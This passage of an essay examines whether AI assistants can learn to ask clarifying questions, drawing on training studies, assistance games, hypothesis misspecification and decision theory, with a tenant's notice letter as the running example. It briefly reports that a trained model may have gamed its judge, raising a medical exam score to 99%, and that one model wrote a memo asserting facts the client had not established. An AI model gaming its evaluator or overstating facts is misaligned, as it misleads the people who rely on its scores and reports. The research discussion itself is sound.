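The trained model recovered the missing details far more often in both sets, so something it learned carried over. Its gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. On the puzzles, accuracy rose more when the model had every detail than when it had to ask, so the improvement could have come from something other than better questions. On the science questions, accuracy rose by 37 points when details were missing and by 19 when they weren't, so better questions may explain some of that gain. But the untrained model's 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test marked an answer wrong unless the model stated a single option on its last line, so some of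 the gain may come from learning to do that.

Another result gives more reason for caution. They trained a second version of the model to correct false claims in users' questions, and its score on ordinary medical exam questions rose from 65% to 99%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. A small model is unlikely to have learned so much medicine by practising conversations. The judge that scored the tests had also awarded points in training, so the model may have learned to write answers that this judge accepted. Other judges agreed closely with it about final answers in a sample of conversations with missing details, but that check didn't cover the medical exam.

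The second version also improved at asking for missing details, though it wasn't trained to do so. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 33% to 62%, matching the version that was. Correcting a false claim and asking about a missing detail both require a model to examine the user's question before answering it. That habit could well be general, but the ability to choose which detail to ask about may not be.

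The model from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained it on open-ended requests, then tested it on ambiguous factual questions. It asked for clarification on about 16% of them, up from 1% before training. A different base model with the same training reached 34%. The habit carried over, but it was much weaker than on open-ended requests, where the first model asked for clarification about 9 times in 10. In a separate test on task-oriented conversations, where the assistant needs particular details to complete a task, the trained Qwen model succeeded 25% of the time, up from 11%. GPT-5.4 succeeded 40% of the time without that training.

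The training in asking questions didn't cover these subjects, but the base models had almost certainly learned about science, logic puzzles and everyday facts from the much larger body of text used in pretraining. The transfer is therefore like that of a lawyer who studied housing law years ago, learns to interview criminal clients, and then interviews tenants better. It supports the idea that part of the skill of asking questions is general, but it doesn't show that a model can ask good questions about a field it doesn't know.

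The most interesting result for generalists is that the small model learned to recover most of the missing details even though it seems to have known very little graduate science, scoring only 31% on complete questions. But spotting a gap in an exam question may require little science. Someone who couldn't do the chemistry might still notice that a question mentions heating a mixture but gives no temperature. The tenant's request for a letter has no such obvious gap, because it reads as complete.

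### Clients who answer every question

A language model played the user in all these interviews, and most of the simulated users had the missing facts, interpreted the questions correctly and answered them readily. Real tenants may not know whether their agreement has a break clause, or may describe it wrongly.

In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested models on each case with four kinds of client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative clients, so testing only with cooperative clients would have made the models look better. Clients who challenged them caused less trouble, perhaps because people who argue tend to reveal a lot. In one case, a reluctant client gave evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. Kimi K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable,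 although the client had established neither.

The omissions are artificial too. In the LexPilot cases, the client leaves out only facts that the court treated as central. This makes the test fair to score, but it also means that every case has an important gap and every missing fact is relevant. A real tenant might leave out twenty facts, of which two matter. Models trained on questions with facts deliberately removed may learn to recognise signs of the removal, which real requests don't have.

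A court's reasons are at least a better guide to what mattered than the details a language model happened to delete. But they cover only the case the parties brought. If nobody at the trial asked whether a lodger shared a kitchen with her landlord, the judgment won't mention it, and a model that asks about it will get no credit.

### Varying knowledge and training separately

To test whether asking good questions depends on field knowledge, researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for volunteers to four copies of one model. They would train one copy on documents about a field, one on asking questions about other subjects, one on both, and one on neither. Unlike volunteers, the copies would start out identical, and each could interview thousands of clients.

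Researchers could invent the tenancy law of an imaginary country, since the original model would already know something about any real field. In that country, the length of notice would depend on who paid for the boiler. A model that relied on its knowledge of English law would ask about the fixed term, but the right question would be the newcomer's question about the boiler.

The researchers would first give each copy all the facts, to check that only the two that had studied the invented law could apply it. Then each copy would interview the same clients, some of them forgetful or reluctant. A separate model that knew the law would choose the letter from each transcript, like the person with that role in the experiment with volunteers.

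If knowledge is enough, the copy trained only on the law should ask about the boiler. If asking is a general skill that can make up for missing knowledge, the copy trained only to ask questions should do much better than the copy with no extra training, perhaps by inviting tenants to describe everything about their home. If the skill depends on field knowledge, training in asking questions should help mainly the copy that was also trained on the law.

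## Whether an AI assistant can ask about what it has not considered

An assistant that had never studied the imaginary country's law might still have a reason to ask tenants to describe their homes, depending on how it represents what it doesn't know.

### A helper who doesn't know the goal

Researchers usually model an assistant that is unsure what someone wants as a player in an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a two-player game in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the idea, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the big difference between the players is that the person knows the goal, while the system has to learn it through their interactions.

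*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines a game between a person and an assistant. A set $\Theta$ contains the goals the person might have. Both players know how likely each goal is at the start, but only the person knows which one is real. They act in turn or together, and each observes the other's actions and the state of the world. The assistant can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities over the goals.

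In one of their examples, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so on her own she would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because her own items are worth only 0.02 less and showing the robot that her preference is weak makes its items worth 4.1 more.

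Asking a question is one of the assistant's moves in the same game, and answering it is one of the person's. As with the lawyer's question about the lease, a question is worth asking when the answer could change what the assistant does next and improve the result enough to justify the effort of asking.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with reward learning, in which a system first builds a model of what the person wants and then acts on it, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). An assistant in an assistance game can keep learning while it acts. It could write the date and address on the tenant's letter while she looks for her agreement, and ask about the notice period only when it needs the answer.

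### What the set leaves out

Somebody has to specify $\Theta$, the set of possible preferences, before the game starts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistants that learn over many rounds, but it still defines the person's strategy as a rule that assigns an action to each preference in a given set.

The tenant's notice period isn't in that set, and it isn't a preference at all. Her goal is to leave without owing extra rent, which an assistant could easily guess. The notice period is a fact about the world, and in the 2016 game both players can see the state of the world. To model her case, we have to let the assistant be unsure about facts as well. Let each hypothesis $h$ combine what she might want with what her situation might be. After hearing an answer $a$, the assistant updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

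$$P(h\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(a)}$$

If the assistant assigns a hypothesis zero probability, no answer it thought possible can raise that probability. A hypothesis missing from the set doesn't appear in the formula.

The question "Does your agreement require two months' notice?" is equally likely to get a yes under all eight of the newcomer's possible letters, so $P(a\mid h)$ equals $P(a)$ for each of them. Neither answer changes the letters' probabilities or which letter is best, so asking takes effort without improving the choice.

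This is the formal version of the circularity argument. It applies even to a perfect reasoner, because calculating more accurately doesn't add a missing hypothesis. But it covers only specific questions that an assistant chooses for their calculated value. An assistant could still ask out of habit, or because it suspects that its set of hypotheses is incomplete.

The argument also applies less well to language models, which don't usually work from an explicit list of hypotheses. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about break clauses and still not mention them when someone asks for a friendly letter. It is more like a lawyer who forgot to consider the lease than like the newcomer. Asking it "What can go wrong when a tenant gives notice?" might be enough to make it mention break clauses.

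### Behaviour that fits none of the goals

Researchers call a hypothesis space misspecified when it leaves out the truth. A person's behaviour sometimes reveals the omission, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, studies how a robot could detect it. In one example, a robot carrying a coffee mug considers only how far the mug should be from the table. A person pushes the robot to keep the mug upright. The robot can't represent uprightness, so it treats the push as information about distance, learns a preference the person doesn't have, and starts to move back and forth.

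Their remedy is to have the robot estimate how well any of its goals explains what the person did. A common model says that a person chooses action $u$ with a probability that grows with its value:

$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{\beta\,U_\theta(u)}$$

Here $U_\theta(u)$ is how good the action is for someone with goal $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how closely behaviour follows the goal. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random. If two actions differ in value by 1, a person with $\beta=3$ picks the better one about 95% of the time. If the push doesn't make sense under any goal in the set, the robot estimates a low $\beta$ and learns little from the push. In the mug example this greatly reduced the false learning but, as Bobu and colleagues stress, it didn't tell the robot what the person wanted.

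An assistant could treat a low estimate as a cue to ask. Suppose the tenant reads a draft and replies, "But I signed for a year." None of the eight letters makes that reply likely, so the assistant has a reason to say, "Tell me more about that." A low estimate can also mean that the person is distracted or made a mistake, but an open question is reasonable then too.

This works only if the person reacts to the problem. The person with the mug could see it tilting. But if the tenant approves a draft with the wrong notice period, the assistant gets the reply it would expect if one of its eight letters were right.

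### Adding goals during the conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, try to do without a fixed list of goals. In their "open-universe" assistance games, the person has a changing set of goals described in ordinary language, and the assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after a clarifying question.

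Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for every goal a sentence could express, so the system GOOD approximates them. A language model proposes sets of goals from the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, it compares the sets in pairs. The likelier set gains two winning points and the other gains two losing points, with smaller changes for ties. A set's score is its winning points divided by its total points, so a set with six winning points and two losing points scores 0.75. The assistant acts on high-scoring sets and can ask about the others.

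In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did the scoring, though their scores agreed well with human raters' on smaller sets of shopping and household tasks.

A separate test by Ma and colleagues is more informative about missing hypotheses. It used 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In one condition, the system chose from 20 candidates, four rewordings of each option. In the other, it had to come up with ten candidates of its own.

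| Method | Right answer among the candidates | System generated the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates in pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Picking the likeliest (GPT-5.4-mini) | 59% | 32% |
| Answering directly, without candidates (GPT-5.4-mini) | – | 37% |

The pairwise method never failed when the right answer was among the options provided, but it had no advantage when the system had to generate the answer first. The figures don't include how often the right answer was among the ten candidates, and a model's own candidates may be harder to tell apart than an examiner's wrong options. Still, the pattern resembles the results for the Battleship players, who were much better at recognising good questions than at inventing them.

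Replacing a fixed list of goals with ordinary language therefore makes it possible to add a missing one, but the user or the model still has to bring it up. A model can easily generate "no dairy" because its training data includes many people who avoid dairy. The tenant's case is harder because nothing she says suggests the missing possibility, and she won't add it herself.

### Leaving room for a problem without a name

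An assistant can assign some probability to a problem it can't describe, just as the newcomer can suspect that he is missing something. In *Awareness of unawareness* (2017), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø develop a theory of choice for people who expect that they may learn something they can't now imagine. These people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence. They also assign it a utility, although they can't describe it and it may not exist.

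Suppose an assistant has its eight letters but also gives a 5% probability to an unnamed problem that would cost the tenant £2,000. The expected loss is

$$0.05\times £2{,}000=£100$$

If an open question such as "What else should I know about your tenancy?" were certain to reveal the problem in time to avoid it, the assistant should be willing to pay up to £100 to ask it. It would still assign no value to asking about the notice period, because it is unaware that notice periods vary.

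The tenant has to know the relevant fact and mention it, and the assistant has to see why it matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the unnamed problem and $L$ the loss it would cause. If $r$ is the chance that the tenant mentions the fact, and $s$ is the chance that the assistant then understands it and avoids the loss, the invitation is worth

$$V=p\,r\,s\,L-c$$

If the tenant mentions her one-year term 30% of the time and the assistant recognises its significance in half of those cases, the invitation is worth £15 before its cost, not £100. Evidence from doctors' consultations suggests that people readily raise what they came to discuss, but the tenant didn't come to discuss the length of her lease. If she doesn't know what her agreement says, $r$ is zero and the invitation is worthless for this purpose.

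People may also be unsure of their own goals. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models this with simulations in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which of several options is best. When the robot ignored that the person was learning, its help was worse than no help in almost every case. A tenant may not have decided whether she wants to leave or just wants the landlord to treat the mould. Asking about her goal won't settle this, because she may first need to find out what the landlord would agree to.

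### Where the 5% comes from

Karni and Vierø base their theory on people's choices. If someone's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the theory can represent those choices as coming from a belief about unknown consequences. It doesn't determine what that belief should be. Two assistants could both be consistent even if one gave the unnamed problem a probability of 0.1% and the other gave it 50%.

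A record of past observations can help someone estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, without knowing what that kind will be. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a charity has written 200 letters and run into ten kinds of problem exactly once each, the chance that the next letter will bring a new kind is about 10/200, or 5%.

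But the charity has to find out about its failures. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant at least sees how well each pair of actions turned out, though it can't work out how well other pairs would have done. A tenant who has to pay an extra month's rent may never tell the charity's assistant. The record also becomes less useful when the law changes, as it did in May 2026, because tenants may run into problems that weren't possible before.

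The estimate of $p$ doesn't have to be accurate if the question takes little time to answer. With $r$ and $s$ as above, the invitation is worth £300 times $p$. If it takes £3 worth of the tenant's time, it is worth making whenever $p$ is above 1%. By the lawyer's original figures, the chance that the lease required two months' notice was 30%, so an assistant that estimated 5% would badly underestimate it but still be right to ask.

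The assistant would also need a rough idea of how bad the problem could be. An unnamed problem with a birthday poem might cause a few seconds of embarrassment, so the same invitation would waste time there. The assistant needs to know that mistakes in letters about leases can be expensive. Most adults have this knowledge of the field, which is far less than an understanding of housing law.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson point out that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose the assistant thinks a posted letter and an emailed one are equally likely, then learns that leases can contain break clauses and that some of these require notice by post. It should now think the posted letter more likely. So it can't always account for a new possibility by reducing every old probability by the same proportion. It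 has to reconsider what the old possibilities meant.

### Trying to help and knowing how

Alignment writers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance is a failure of alignment. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an AI that buys a woman apples because it thinks she likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges, and knowing more about her would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

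Christiano applied this to asking questions as well. In deciding whether to ask about the fruit, an aligned assistant would try to weigh how much the choice mattered to her, how confident it was, and how annoying the question would be. It could judge wrongly and still be aligned. On this view, the assistant that sends the tenant's one-month letter without asking has the right motives but lacks field knowledge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, to include misreading a request.

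The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. More training on tenancy law may be all an assistant needs if it cares what happens to the tenant, but won't help if it doesn't.

Shah liked the separation because it isolates the problem he saw as urgent. He thought a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Wei Dai, another alignment writer, asked how the AI would identify those actions before it knew what people valued. An action that looks minor by one set of values can be disastrous by another.

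Dai's question concerns values, but a similar question arises about domain knowledge. A tenant usually can't withdraw a valid notice to end a tenancy unless the landlord agrees, but to someone who knows no housing law, emailing that notice looks as easy to undo as sending any other email. An assistant without this knowledge could send the notice without asking, even if its policy is to ask before doing anything irreversible, because it wouldn't realise that the policy applied.

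*AvE* (2020) proposes helping a person without inferring their goal, by rewarding an assistant partly for increasing the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much control they have over what happens next. Such an assistant might hold the letter back while the tenant still has several ways to leave. But estimating her control requires a model of what each action makes possible, and an assistant that doesn't know a notice is binding would not count sending one as a loss of control. *AvE* could calculate empowerment directly only in simple environments.

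Good motives therefore don't guarantee that an assistant will recognise when to ask or know whom to consult. The tenant asked for help with a letter, so an assistant that takes her request at face value might consult a guide to business writing. Christiano's definition allows for such mistakes, but they still cost the tenant £2,000.

### Looking it up

An assistant that suspects it is missing something can consult a document or a specialist before it asks the tenant. If it reads a good guide to ending a tenancy, it will learn about fixed terms and break clauses and can then ask the question a lawyer would ask. This is the strongest reply to the formal circularity, because a search adds hypotheses the assistant had not considered. It does not answer the weaker version of the argument, because the guide's author still needed expertise.

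We can compare the options with invented figures. Suppose, as before, that the unnamed problem has a 5% probability and would cost £2,000, and that the open invitation prevents the loss 15% of the time.

| Assistant's next step | Chance of preventing the loss | Cost | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation to the tenant | 15% | £3 | £12 |
| Read a housing guide, then ask a specific question | 80% | £5 | £75 |
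| Pass the case to a housing lawyer | 95% | £60 | £35 |

The guide is the best single choice. If the lawyer would catch everything the guide does and more, consulting her as well would prevent the loss in another 15% of cases. At a 5% probability, that is worth £15, less than the £60 it would cost. At the lawyer's own estimate of 30%, it would be worth £90. The probability estimate therefore matters when help is expensive, though it hardly mattered for an open invitation, and an assistant ignorant of the field is poorly placed to make it.

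Someone defending the circularity argument could object that the assistant still has to know when to search and what to search for. But it doesn't need to know when. It can't pass every letter to a lawyer, but a search takes only a few seconds, so it can run one before every letter, contract or form without deciding which ones are risky.

Choosing what to search for is harder. Searching for "How to write a friendly letter to a landlord" will turn up advice on tone, which fits the assistant's existing view of the problem. Searching for "What can go wrong when a tenant gives notice?" is much more likely to turn up break clauses. In any field, the assistant can name what the person is about to do and ask how it goes wrong. Here, it only needs to recognize that a letter ending a lease is a notice, which today's language models can surely do.

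Models may also have learned most of the guide's contents already, as the small model in the *INFOGATHERER* tests seemed to have. In well-known fields, searching may help mainly by prompting a model to use what it has already learned. It should help more with local rules and recent changes, which the model is less likely to have learned.

The assistant can't tell from a document alone that it is reading the wrong one. Like the charity's form, an excellent guide for tenants could lead the assistant to write a confident but mistaken letter for a lodger. A specialist has an advantage because she can redirect a badly chosen question, as the experienced aerospace designers could for novices. The assistant could get some of that benefit by checking who a guide is for and asking the tenant whether she fits the description. It should also check the guide's date, which requires no knowledge of housing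 law.
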